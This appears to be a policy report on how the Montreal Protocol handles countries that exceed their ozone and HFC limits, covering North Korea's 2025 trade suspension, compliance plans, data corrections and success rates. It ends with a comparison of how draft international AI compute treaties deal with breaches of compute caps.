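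Motive probably mattered most. The United States and Russia were late with work they had agreed to do and were still doing, so a schedule suited the problem. Iran was exceeding its limits to gain leverage in its quarrel over American sanctions. A schedule for Iran alone would have removed that leverage without settling the quarrel, so Iran had no reason to accept one.

Power only partly explains why the parties were lenient with some countries and harsh with Iran. It helps to explain why nobody tried to punish the United States or Russia, and Iran's ambassador made a similar argument in 2011, when he accused the United States of wanting a discriminatory system. But Libya was weak and got the same terms as those two countries, and the other parties were just as lenient with Iran in 2016, when its excess was small and easy to ship away.

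## Ozone plans from 2014 to 2026, and the first suspension of trade

In November 2025 the parties to the Montreal Protocol suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, the only country they treated this way between 2014 and 2026. This was their first use of item C, the most severe response on their list. Like many countries before it, North Korea had missed benchmarks in its plan. Its case was unusual because it had also stopped answering letters, and because UN sanctions over its weapons programmes had cut off the aid that developing countries' plans normally depend on.

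### North Korea's plan

Developing countries' deadline for ending CFCs passed in 2010, and after 2013 the new cases mostly concerned HCFCs and later HFCs. Developing countries had to freeze their HCFCs in 2013 at their average level for 2009 and 2010. The limit fell to 90 percent of that baseline in 2015, 65 percent in 2020 and 32.5 percent in 2025. North Korea both makes and imports HCFCs, so it has separate limits for production and consumption.

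The parties first found North Korea in non-compliance in 2014. In 2019 it exceeded its limits on both HCFC production and consumption, and in 2020 the parties adopted a plan, decision XXXII/6, for it to return to compliance in 2023. The table shows its results in ODP-tonnes. The figures for the three years with missed benchmarks come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*. The treaty limits are percentages of North Korea's baselines, which work out at about 27.6 ODP-tonnes for production and 78.0 for consumption.

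| Year | Treaty limit, production | Treaty limit, consumption | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24.8 | 70.2 | Over the treaty limit | Over the treaty limit |
| 2020 | 17.9 | 50.7 | Within the plan | Within the plan |
| 2021 | 17.9 | 50.7 | 24.81 (plan: 24.80) | 58.03 (plan: 58.00) |
| 2022 | 17.9 | 50.7 | Within the plan | Within the plan |
| 2023 | 17.9 | 50.7 | 24.77 (plan: 0) | 57.76 (plan: 33.20) |
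| 2024 | 17.9 | 50.7 | 21.61 (plan: 17.9) | 51.43 (plan: 50.7) |

In 2021, North Korea consumed only 0.03 ODP-tonnes more than its plan allowed, equivalent to about half a tonne of HCFC-22, the most common gas in the group.

North Korea missed its 2023 benchmarks by a lot, apparently because it had not stopped making HCFCs. In 2021 the plan allowed it to make 24.80 ODP-tonnes and consume 58.00, which left room for 33.20 of net imports. In 2023 it could make none and consume 33.20, so the plan required it to stop production but let it import as much as before. It made 24.77 ODP-tonnes that year, almost the same as two years earlier.

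From 2024 the plan reverted to the treaty's own limits, which would have let North Korea start production again. North Korea exceeded these limits too, though by less, with production about a fifth over and consumption 1.4 percent over.

### Three cautions and no reply

The parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024 that they would consider item C if it did not return to compliance. At the time of the second caution, the country had missed only the 2021 benchmark. The amount at issue was half a tonne of gas, so it seems unlikely that anyone wanted to stop trade, and the Committee mainly wanted a reply. By July 2025 the Committee had adopted five recommendations on the case and the Secretariat had sent repeated reminders, but North Korea did not provide the explanation for 2021, the revised plan or the progress report on new national policies that the Committee wanted.

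North Korea kept reporting its production and consumption. It could have reported 57.99 ODP-tonnes for 2021 instead of 58.03, and the Committee would have had trouble disproving that figure. The government either was fairly honest about its figures or did not care much what the Committee did with them.

The government explained its position only after the suspension. In a diplomatic note of December 2025, which UNEP summarizes, it said that the cuts in its plan had depended on renewed foreign help with equipment and technology, and that this help never came. It called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said that it would continue to meet its international obligations, although it did not expect any cooperation. In July 2026 one of its diplomats told the Secretariat that the country could not return to compliance because UN sanctions blocked the technical and financial assistance it was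 due as a developing country.

The record supports part of this. UNEP and UNIDO, the two UN agencies that had worked with North Korea, confirmed that the sanctions had ended all their HCFC projects there. North Korea still cut its consumption by at least 17 percent between 2019 and 2021, but it failed to end production, which would have removed over 40 percent of its supply. Ending production is the step for which a country would most need foreign money and equipment that runs on other gases. Russia closed its factories only after donors had agreed to compensate them, and nobody could make North Korea a similar offer.

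The lack of aid is a reasonable excuse for the missed tonnages, but it does not explain more than three years without a reply, because a government doesn't need foreign equipment to answer a letter. UNEP could also have given North Korea information and other non-financial help, but North Korea never asked. The 2020 plan did not explicitly mention the sanctions, although they were already in force, so North Korea had accepted benchmarks without openly making them conditional on sanctions relief.

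### What the suspension could affect

The parties suspended all HCFC imports and exports between North Korea and other members. They said this would "assist" North Korea in returning to compliance, much as the Committee had once presented a halt to CFC sales as help for Azerbaijan. The suspension does not cover other gases or affect North Korea's membership of the treaty. It lasts until North Korea's reported data show that the country is back in compliance and the Committee recommends ending the suspension, or until the parties decide otherwise.

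There may have been little trade to stop. The Secretariat told the Committee in July 2026 that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. A few had reported small imports from the country in 2025.

North Korea's own figures do not fit this. Subtracting production from consumption gives net imports of about 33 ODP-tonnes in 2023 and 30 in 2024. If all of the 2024 amount was HCFC-22, it was roughly 540 tonnes of gas. Some exporters may have left these sales out of their reports, or smugglers may have supplied the gas. Exporters named a destination for 99 percent of the controlled substances they reported shipping in 2024, but the remaining 1 percent could perhaps include a few hundred tonnes sent to North Korea. North Korea's figures may also be estimates. The 2021 results were so close to the benchmarks that officials could have derived them from the plan, though a government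 that manages its imports by quota would report similar numbers.

If the imports were unreported or illegal, the exporting countries must find and stop them for the suspension to work. The Secretariat will flag any trade that a party reports, but parties were reporting no exports to North Korea even before the suspension. The suspension may mainly affect North Korea's own small exports. Because exports are subtracted when consumption is calculated, blocking them would slightly raise North Korea's consumption figure, which the parties want to reduce.

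Even a complete halt to trade would not bring North Korea back into compliance. With no imports or exports, its consumption would equal its production, which was 21.61 ODP-tonnes in 2024. That would be under the 2025 consumption limit of about 25.4, but more than twice the production limit, which fell to about 9.0 that year. The suspension could continue indefinitely, because it does not directly limit what the country's factories produce.

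The parties had little else to withhold. Most developing countries have reason to fear losing money from the Multilateral Fund, but North Korea had already lost its projects because of the sanctions. The other members also gave up almost nothing, since none of them had declared sales to North Korea. The suspension shows that the parties are willing to use item C after repeated cautions, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a country with valuable trade.

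### Talks about another plan

The search for a plan continued after the suspension. During a treaty meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, Secretariat officials spoke several times with a member of North Korea's mission to Thailand, after earlier attempts to reach the country had failed. They proposed a regular channel of communication and offered to discuss a way forward, which might include a new plan that took the sanctions into account. They could not offer to have the sanctions lifted, because that was outside their mandate. The Secretariat knew of no precedent for the situation.

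A few days later the Implementation Committee discussed how to get North Korea to talk. One member suggested asking a country on better terms with North Korea to mediate. Another proposed an online workshop, which would not require travel. UNEP had invited North Korea to regional meetings but could not pay for its travel, so it had not attended those held outside Bangkok. The Committee asked the Secretariat to look into the workshop and to explain which parts of a new plan the sanctions would affect. If North Korea did not reply properly within 60 days, the Secretariat was to look for other ways to reach it, including through a third party.

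A new plan would not automatically end the suspension. The Secretariat pointed out that the trade measure applies until the data show compliance, so North Korea would have to follow its new schedule without the benefit countries normally get for accepting one. The parties could decide to lift the suspension earlier, and they may have to if they want North Korea to agree to a plan. The plan would also have to work with very little aid. It could include import quotas and better recycling, but ending production would be as hard as it was in 2023.

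It is too early to judge the suspension by its results. As of July 2026, North Korea had not yet reported its figures for 2025, which would cover less than two months of the suspension. Its figures for 2026, the first full year of the suspension, are due at the end of September 2027.

### Kazakhstan, Libya and Israel

The other HCFC plans of this period caused much less trouble. Kazakhstan has one of the longest. The parties adopted the current version in 2017 and agreed to monitor it until 2030. From 2025 the plan allows no HCFC consumption except for a few specific uses that the treaty permits until 2030. Kazakhstan kept to the plan in 2024, and the Committee gave the country until 15 September 2026 to report for 2025.

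In 2026 Kazakhstan also had a seat on the Multilateral Fund's 14-country Executive Committee. A country in good standing can therefore help decide how to fund other countries' plans while it is still working through its own compliance plan.

Libya's plan, which the Committee closed in 2025, led to a dispute about what counted as a ban. Such disputes are more likely over promised policies than over tonnages, because a reported tonnage can be compared directly with the benchmark. Newer plans still contain vague promises. Israel will require its defence forces to buy equipment that uses uncontrolled refrigerants "where feasible". Saint Vincent and the Grenadines will either ban equipment that uses the HFCs that cause the most warming or adopt a policy to gradually reduce imports of that equipment.

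Israel's consumption was back within its limit before the parties had considered its plan. The wartime order that led to its excess consumption in 2024 remained in force until 28 October 2025, but Israel consumed only 0.47 ODP-tonnes in 2025.

The earlier imports may help explain this. The treaty counts gas in the year it enters a country, so hospitals and the armed forces could have spent 2025 using gas that Israel bought in 2024. Over the two years, Israel consumed a total of 4.80 ODP-tonnes, nearly 50% more than the allowed total of about 3.2.

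Israel told the Committee in July 2026 that it would retire the defence sector's old HCFC cooling systems by the end of 2027 and use recovered or recycled gas in any that it could not replace. Recycling had barely begun. Israel had set up a facility several years earlier, but nobody wanted recovered HCFCs at the time, so it now has to restart the plant.

### The first HFC cases

Most developing countries' limits on HFCs began only in 2024, so the parties have little experience of enforcing them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total. Countries draw up these funding plans whether or not they have exceeded a limit.

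The parties also made decisions on four countries' HFCs at the meeting where they suspended North Korea's trade. Cabo Verde's excess became known later. The tonnages below are in CO2-equivalent.

| Country | Year | Limit | Reported | Excess | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 2023 | 424,270 | 457,613 | 8% | No plan submitted |
| Zambia | 2024 | 699,513 | 1,166,837 | 67% | Cleared by corrected data |
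| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2024 | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% | Plan to return in 2027 |
| Cabo Verde | 2024 | 38,791 | 108,546 | 180% | No answer to two letters |
| Mali | 2024 | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% | Seeking a higher baseline |

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had the only new HFC plan under consideration. The parties refused its first proposal, which would have allowed about ten years of breach, and told it to submit a new plan once the Fund had approved its first-stage HFC plan. By then they would know what money and projects the country could count on.

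It submitted the new plan in June 2026 without waiting for the Fund, to which it intended to apply only in December. The government said it was developing the two plans together and that they would be consistent. But when it promised to return to compliance in 2027, it had not finished the survey of the refrigeration sector that should show how much gas it needs.

The new date is more believable than it looks, because the country was under its limit in 2025. The plan then allows it to go 42 percent over in 2026. The total for the two years is 53,601 tonnes, only 6 percent more than the 50,560 allowed. Much of the planned breach comes from counting each year separately. Under a multi-year limit like Kyoto's, the country could have carried most of its unused allowance from 2025 into 2026.

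The parties can still reasonably worry that the situation in 2026 will continue in later years. UNEP's representative told the Committee that demand for HFCs was growing fast because the economy depends heavily on tourism. Cooling equipment that hotels install in 2026 will need refrigerant for years.

Tajikistan's excess was the smallest of the five but may become one of the more difficult to correct. In 2024 it consumed 456,901 tonnes, almost exactly as much as in 2023 and 8 percent over its limit. Under the schedule for five former Soviet states, that limit dropped in 2025 from 95 to 65 percent of the baseline, or about 290,000 tonnes for Tajikistan. If its consumption stays where it was, it will be 57 percent over the new limit. A plan could have dealt with the smaller excess before the limit fell. The parties asked for a plan by 31 March 2026, but Tajikistan sent none. In July 2026 the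 Committee asked again for a plan, by 15 September.

### Correcting the figures

A country that appears to have exceeded its limit can also avoid a finding of non-compliance by showing that its data were wrong. Zambia had counted its refrigerant blends twice, and it checked the corrected total against records from its revenue authority and statistics agency. UNEP's report of July 2026 describes the mistake inaccurately. It gives Zambia's original figure as 857,857 tonnes for 2023, but the parties had relied on 1,166,837 tonnes, and Zambia had no HFC limit until 2024.

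Parties have often corrected their data since the HFC limits began. Corrections eliminated half of the sixteen apparent excesses for 2024. By mid-July 2026, when 113 parties had reported for 2025, the Secretariat had found eight more apparent excesses. Eritrea, Panama and Zambia had already resolved theirs by correcting their data, and the Secretariat was still waiting for explanations from Argentina, Congo, Mali, Mongolia and the Solomon Islands. Eritrea and Zambia had also needed corrections for 2024, so their reporting problems had continued.

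HFCs are particularly easy to miscount because traders sell many of them as blends. A customs office may record a cylinder under the name of the blend, while the treaty's limits depend on the gases inside it. Countries may report to the Secretariat by blend, by individual gas, or by a combination of the two, and officials at the Multilateral Fund still have difficulty reconciling these reports with the ones the Fund receives. They have found fewer errors since the Fund introduced online reporting.

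A government could revise its figures until they fit under the limit. The Committee has some protection against this because exporters report where they send their gas and importers report where theirs comes from. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent the exporters' figures to 161 destination countries. The comparison is incomplete because importers named a source for only 72 percent of the imports they reported for 2024. Zambia also did its own checking, although it used records produced by other government bodies.

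The Committee is stricter about baselines, which affect every later limit. Armenia wants its HFC baseline raised by 56 percent. The Committee considered the request at four meetings in a row and found the evidence insufficient each time. Armenia has admitted gaps in its past controls and says it had trouble tracking blends and online purchases. The Committee has agreed to wait for a verification of Armenia's consumption, due in 2027.

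Somalia wants to raise its figure for 2022 by 172 percent. Part of its problem is that the intelligence agency monitors imported chemicals and certain gases, and the environment ministry cannot easily get the agency's records. Mali says that customs papers and invoices are unavailable because of insecurity since 2012. It based its new figures on a survey and extrapolated to sectors the survey did not cover. Both explanations are plausible, and the Committee gave the two countries more time. But the countries with the worst records are also likely to have the worst baselines, so a strict rule on documents can leave them with limits that were never realistic.

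Countries do not always revise their figures to help themselves. Belize asked for a 67 percent cut in its baseline to correct its unit conversion mistake, which would leave it with a much lower limit. The Secretariat's own check of the data matched the new figures, and the Committee sent the parties a draft decision approving the change.

Some countries have no baseline. By July 2026, six countries that had recently joined the HFC amendment had missed the deadline for supplying one or more years of baseline data. Two of them, Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia, sat on the Implementation Committee and left the room during the discussion. Until the data arrive, nobody can properly calculate the six countries' limits or tell whether they have exceeded them. The Committee can pursue them only for failing to report, which is much less serious than consuming too much.

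The drafts on Belize, Israel and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines went to the Meeting of the Parties in Kigali in November 2026. The parties adopted 22 decisions, and the Ozone Secretariat lists the Fund's new budget and further scientific work on HFC-23 among the main results. The parties could not agree on a text to improve import licensing, data reporting and the fight against illegal trade, even for voluntary measures, and will take the subject up again in 2027.

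## How often the plans have worked

Honduras missed its 2004 benchmark for methyl bromide and got new dates in 2005, and the parties have taken no individual decision on it since. Whether its plan worked depends on whether success means meeting the benchmarks on time, getting back within the treaty limit however late, or staying within the limit after that. Honduras did not meet its benchmarks on time, but it probably did the other two.

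A country can meet its plan's benchmark and still exceed the treaty limit. Kazakhstan's HCFC plan allowed 0.5 ODP-tonnes in 2024, when the treaty limit was 0.2, according to UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025). Kazakhstan reported 0.25 tonnes, and the Committee noted with appreciation that it had kept its commitment. UNEP's record of that meeting does not make clear whether the figure is in ODP-tonnes or plain tonnes of HCFC-22. If it is in ODP-tonnes, Kazakhstan met its benchmark but exceeded the treaty limit by a quarter. If it is in plain tonnes, the country was far below both.

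### Counting from the Secretariat's lists

Nobody seems to have published a success rate for the ozone plans on any of these measures. Some of the thousand or so entries in the Secretariat's online list of Committee recommendations carry labels such as "Compliance with plan of action", but counting the labels would miss some successes. Among the 2025 entries, Libya has the favourable label and North Korea the unfavourable one. Kazakhstan has neither, because the Committee noted its good result without adopting a numbered recommendation.

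The list of the parties' decisions by country is more useful, at least for judging whether countries stay in compliance. By November 2025 it contained 156 decisions on 74 parties. Seven countries (Russia, Libya, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and North Korea) accounted for a quarter of the decisions. The totals can overstate the number of breaches, because the parties often dealt with one breach in two decisions, as they did with Albania.

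A fairer rule is to take every country with an individual decision between 1995 and 2006 and check whether it had another in 2009 or later. The gap leaves two years for unfinished business. Applied to UNEP's list, with today's 198 parties as the total, the rule gives these figures:

| | Parties | With a decision in 2009 or later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual decision in 1995–2006 | 61 | 14 | 23% |
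| No individual decision in 1995–2006 | 137 | 13 | 9% |

About three-quarters of the countries with an early case never had another. But as a group, the countries with an early case were more than twice as likely as other countries to have a later one. An early breach was a sign of lasting weakness that the plans did not remove.

These figures are rough. The titles of the decisions do not show which countries had a plan, and some cases, such as Serbia's over missing baseline data, did not involve exceeding a limit. The list also leaves out decisions on groups of countries. A later decision isn't always a relapse. Micronesia's in 2009, for example, has "Compliance" in its title. A later decision can also concern a different gas. Kazakhstan met its benchmark of zero for methyl bromide in 2015, according to UNEP, the same year it exceeded its limit for HCFCs.

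At least eight countries missed benchmarks in their plans, but the full number cannot be established. The parties adopted nine plans for Russia and its neighbours in 1998 and 1999, and at least four of these countries (Russia, Estonia, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan) missed a benchmark. By the Dakar meeting of December 2005, Honduras, Uruguay, Kazakhstan, and Bosnia and Herzegovina had also missed benchmarks. Missing a date was common, and most countries that did so suffered little for it.

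### The Secretariat's review of ten years

In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/9*, adopted in 2024, the parties asked the Secretariat to analyse ten years of compliance cases without naming the parties involved. The analysis, which UNEP published in July 2025, covers 20 Committee meetings between July 2015 and October 2024. In that time the parties declared only five members to be over a limit. The list of decisions shows that these were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Libya and North Korea.

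The two paragraphs on plans of action give no success rate. They describe one recurring problem, which is that the Committee cannot take a case any further when a country sends no updates and ignores questions and invitations, so the breach can continue. The Secretariat also left out persistent non-compliance by a single country, including repeated failure to report on a plan, so the analysis is least informative about the plans that went worst.

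Three of the five countries appear to be back within their limits. The Committee congratulated Libya on its return in 2025. Guatemala was not among the sixteen countries with a possible excess for 2024. Bosnia and Herzegovina was, but the parties revised its baselines, including its HCFC figure for 2009, which put it in compliance without requiring a cut. Whether Kazakhstan is within its limits depends on the unit of its 2024 figure. North Korea is still over its limits.

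Five breaches in ten years is very few for a treaty with 198 members. But the period was an easy one. Developing countries' HCFC limits were still fairly loose, and no developing country had yet been found over its HFC limits. At a single meeting in November 2025, the parties declared four countries over their HFC limits, although corrected data later cleared one of them, Zambia.

The analysis also suggests that the procedure starts late. Because countries report late and the Secretariat needs time to check the figures, the Committee may review a breach up to two years after it happened. Some governments warned in advance that they might exceed a limit, but the Committee put off discussing it until they had. The Secretariat suggested acting earlier. Earlier help might well raise the success rate, but it would also make the rate harder to interpret, since some of the countries helped would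 have stayed within their limits anyway.

### Kyoto and chemical weapons beside the ozone plans

Kyoto's record looks much better, mainly because its plans dealt with easier problems. Between 2008 and 2012, the enforcement branch found faulty inventories or other accounting errors in seven countries. All seven corrected them, six within a year. The only country found to have missed its target was Liechtenstein, which had enough units but had forgotten to retire them. Canada left before the branch could rule on its emissions. No country ever carried out a Kyoto plan that required it to cut emissions, so Kyoto's record doesn't show how often such plans work.

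| Cases | Benchmarks met on time | Return to the limit | Staying there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ozone plans of 1998–1999 | At least four countries missed one | Unclear for several | Four had another decision in 2009 or later |
| Five countries over ozone limits, 2015–2024 | North Korea in two years of five; Kazakhstan in 2024; others unclear | Three, with Kazakhstan unclear | No later finding against those three |
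| Kyoto accounting faults | Six of seven resolved within 12 months | Seven of seven | Unclear |
| Kyoto missed target | Most measures complete before the plan was submitted | Liechtenstein, by retiring units | No later target to meet |
| Chemical weapons plans of 2012 | One of three met its first date | All three destroyed their declared stocks | Does not apply |

For both ozone and chemical weapons, countries usually got back to the limit, though often late. That is probably the safest conclusion from the counts, but it doesn't settle whether the plans brought them back.

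### Who ends up with a plan

A country that agrees to a plan may already be able to comply. Governments propose their own dates, and some are slow to do so. Tajikistan said in 2025 that it was fully ready to develop a plan, according to UNEP, but it had sent none by July 2026. A success rate calculated only from accepted plans leaves such countries out.

Some governments have also returned to compliance before anyone approved a plan. According to UNEP, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines was back within its HFC limit in 2025, after introducing import restrictions that January. The Secretariat did not ask about the excess until 25 July, so the plan could not have prompted the restrictions, though the treaty limit may have.

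Some of the improvement is probably also due to chance. The Secretariat notices a country in a year when its figure is unusually high, and the next year's figure is likely to be lower whatever anyone does. This matters most for small countries, where a few large shipments can determine the yearly total. Israel's sharp fall in 2025 seems to be partly an example of this, since it may have been using up gas from the year before.

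Selection can also make plans look worse than they are. Countries get plans because they have exceeded a limit, so they tend to have weaker customs services and fewer trained officials than countries that never needed one. The 61 countries had a higher rate of later decisions, as one would expect even if every plan had helped. A simple comparison of countries with and without plans can therefore overstate or understate how much the plans helped.

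### Money, cheaper equipment and threats

Most developing countries with a plan also had money from the Multilateral Fund. By late 2025 the Fund had approved $4.27 billion for more than 10,000 projects, 90 percent of which were complete, according to the *Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that follows the ozone talks closely. The Fund also pays for projects in countries that have never exceeded a limit, and consumption has fallen there too. In 2024 developing countries as a group consumed 35.9 percent of their HCFC baseline, against a limit of 65 percent, though very few of them had an HCFC plan of action. A country that returned to its limit during those years was moving in the same direction as nearly all the others.

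Cheaper substitutes had a similar effect. In 2015 Libya promised to ban the purchase of air conditioners containing HCFCs "in the near future" and to consider an import ban. The import ban came in March 2025. Libya told the Committee that by then the alternatives were cheaper and dominated sales. Units using HCFC-22 made up 0.4 percent of imports through the port of Misurata in 2024. Libya's plan formally counts as a success, but it is hard to credit the ban for a change that had largely happened before it.

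The effect of threatening to cut off supplies is even harder to assess. Since 1998, nearly every decision on a country over its limit has included the same caution, so there are hardly any countries that weren't threatened to compare with. North Korea comes closest to testing a plan and a threat without money. It reduced its consumption but did not close its factories. That suggests money matters a great deal when a country has to stop production, though one isolated country under sanctions is a poor guide to how others would respond.

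Defenders of the procedure can reasonably reply that dozens of poor countries, many with no working import controls, exceeded a limit and then did not need another decision for many years. Money and substitutes do not easily explain this, since the Fund was already paying for projects in some of these countries when they exceeded their limits. It had approved money for Albania, for example, before the parties adopted Albania's plan. The changes after that were dated targets, a promise to license imports and a committee that kept asking about both.

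This argument is strongest for laws and paperwork. Armenia's plan committed it to license methyl bromide imports that its government had discovered only by luck, and cheaper substitutes seem unlikely to have produced a licensing system. The argument is weaker for tonnages, because funded projects take years to finish and consumption may fall when they do, with or without a plan. Most plausibly, the procedure sped up the return to compliance of some countries that lacked controls, while money and substitutes account for most of the fall in consumption, though the counts alone can't establish this.

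### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

All these success rates rest on figures that governments supply. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though the last deadline for ending its production had passed in 2010. The increase was roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, several times the 3,200 ODP-tonnes of CFCs that Nigeria's plan allowed the country in 2004. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

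The compliance procedure had not found any of this, because it starts from reported data and nobody had reported the gas. Checking trade records would not have helped much, since gas made and sold inside one country never crosses a border. The checks were also weak. In 2018, importers gave no source for 45 percent of their reported imports by weight.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018), the parties spent much of their July 2018 working-group meeting discussing how to respond to the emissions. The parties and the Fund then commissioned a series of papers on weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes one from 2019 on possible gaps in the non-compliance procedure. The parties have never taken a decision on an individual country over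 these emissions. Their only such decision on China dates from 2005 and concerns a different group of CFCs.

Emissions had fallen back by about 2019, after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. One of the largest known breaches of the phase-out began and ended without a plan of action, so it would not appear in a tally of plans as either a success or a failure.

Other figures also look too good. Argentina, India and Mexico reported generating HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, in 2024 but releasing none of it. The Environmental Investigation Agency doubts this, because studies have found appreciable emissions even at plants with the best controls. It also points out that developing countries produced 19,976 ODP-tonnes more HCFCs than they consumed between 2014 and 2024, which means they reported exporting more than they imported. Some of that gap could be legal sales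 to richer countries, but sales between developing countries would also create a gap if the importers didn't record them.

The problem is worst for countries that make the gases. A country like Albania, which imports all of its supply, is easier to check because exporters report their sales to it. To hide an excess, its government would need exporters to omit the same shipments from their reports, or smugglers to bring the gases in. The apparent returns to compliance of small importing countries are therefore more believable than a large producer's claim to have made nothing.

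Air measurements can test a big producer's figures, but they would not detect a few dozen tonnes in a small country. In 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring and another $1.8 million to run three planned stations. More stations would make it harder to repeat the CFC-11 episode, but they would not show whether Honduras met a benchmark.

### What comparison would settle it

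The best available test would compare countries that narrowly exceeded a limit with countries that narrowly met it. Bangladesh was about 25 kilograms over its limit for methyl chloroform in 2003 and had to submit a plan. A country 25 kilograms under the same limit would have had nearly the same problem but no plan to submit. If plans work, countries just over the limit should make faster cuts in later years than those just under it, after allowing for funding. The yearly data for this test already exist. The main difficulty is that a government close to its limit can adjust its figures to stay under it, and the two groups could then differ in how honestly they report as well as in luck.

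The new HFC limits offer another comparison, because countries are reaching them with different kinds of help. Late in 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency counted 14 countries whose latest HFC consumption was above their baselines. Eight of them had approved funding plans. Some of the 14 will also get a plan of action, so it may become possible to compare countries with funding alone, an action plan alone, both or neither. With so few countries, only a large difference would be convincing. Using exporters' figures as well as the countries' own would help.

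Two Caribbean neighbours, Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, illustrate how such a comparison might work. Both appeared to exceed their HFC limits for 2024. The parties asked Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for a plan but postponed Saint Lucia's case until it reports its 2026 figures, which are due by the end of September 2027. If Saint Lucia's consumption falls as far as its neighbour's without a plan, that will be weak evidence against the view that plans are what bring consumption down.

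## What AI treaty drafts and rules say about exceeding a limit, 2023 to 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits AI compute or capability. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention creates no obligations specifically for general-purpose models, the kind that a compute limit would cover.

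The United States and China have made narrower agreements. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Outside any treaty, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also made commitments in September as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

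International proposals for governing compute are still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and only drafts address what should happen when a country exceeds a limit. Miotti and Wasil (2023) wrote a complete treaty with 14 articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) listed the provisions they wanted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* but did not draft the text. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. Its companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone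 Dies*.

| Draft | Limit | Who finds a breach | Response | Time to cure a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | No models above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | No body named | States halt the run; enforcement left to later talks | None stated |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by national AI safety institutes | The institutes judge the risk | The state pauses the model's development | None stated |
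| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The United States and China, by consensus | Halt the run; then more monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | None stated |
| *A Tentative Draft* | The same | A council of 15 countries, by majority | The same | None stated |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

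### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti and Wasil propose banning the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the ban covers possession, a country would stay in breach as long as the model existed, even if training had stopped.

The proposed remedy for a training run in progress is to stop it. Each country would have to show, through regular tests, that it could halt a run "before or immediately after it crosses" the limit. It would also need to be able to cut off online access to a dangerous model. Under this wording, a run could go slightly over the limit, but the country would have no time to wind it down.

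The draft has little on what the other countries would do. Members would report anyone suspected of building a highly dangerous system to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency, and settle disputes by talking or "by other peaceful means". The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also left the response of other countries largely undecided in 1987.

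The draft also has no provision for models that already exist. It would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, with no transition period. A country that had a model above 10²⁴ FLOP would be in breach on the first day, and according to Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. Miotti and Wasil expected members to lower the limit over time, as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous. Each reduction could put more existing models over the limit, and the draft gives countries no time to deal with them.

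### A threshold that triggers audits

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals, whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They left the choice of threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

If a model crossed their threshold, the institutes would have to test it during its development, and auditors would have to examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". A country would be in breach only if it let the work continue, not merely because a model had crossed the threshold.

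This draft is closer to a capability limit than the others because the decision to pause depends on test results. Many researchers consider these tests immature. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a government told to pause could plausibly dispute the result. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

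The proposal sets no period for correcting a breach, no penalty for a country that refuses to pause, and no rule for ending a pause. Presumably the developer could resume work once the institutes were satisfied, but with no timetable.

### Thirty-six hours to answer

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval. Unlike Miotti and Wasil, they would let people keep using existing large models, because developers had released many of them openly and nobody could recall them.

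A country that discovered a training run over the limit would have to report it to the agreement's technical body and "halt this training run". The run could resume only with that body's approval. The body could also authorize larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology, so a developer might get permission for a run it had already started. Otherwise, the duty to stop would apply regardless of how far the run exceeded the limit.

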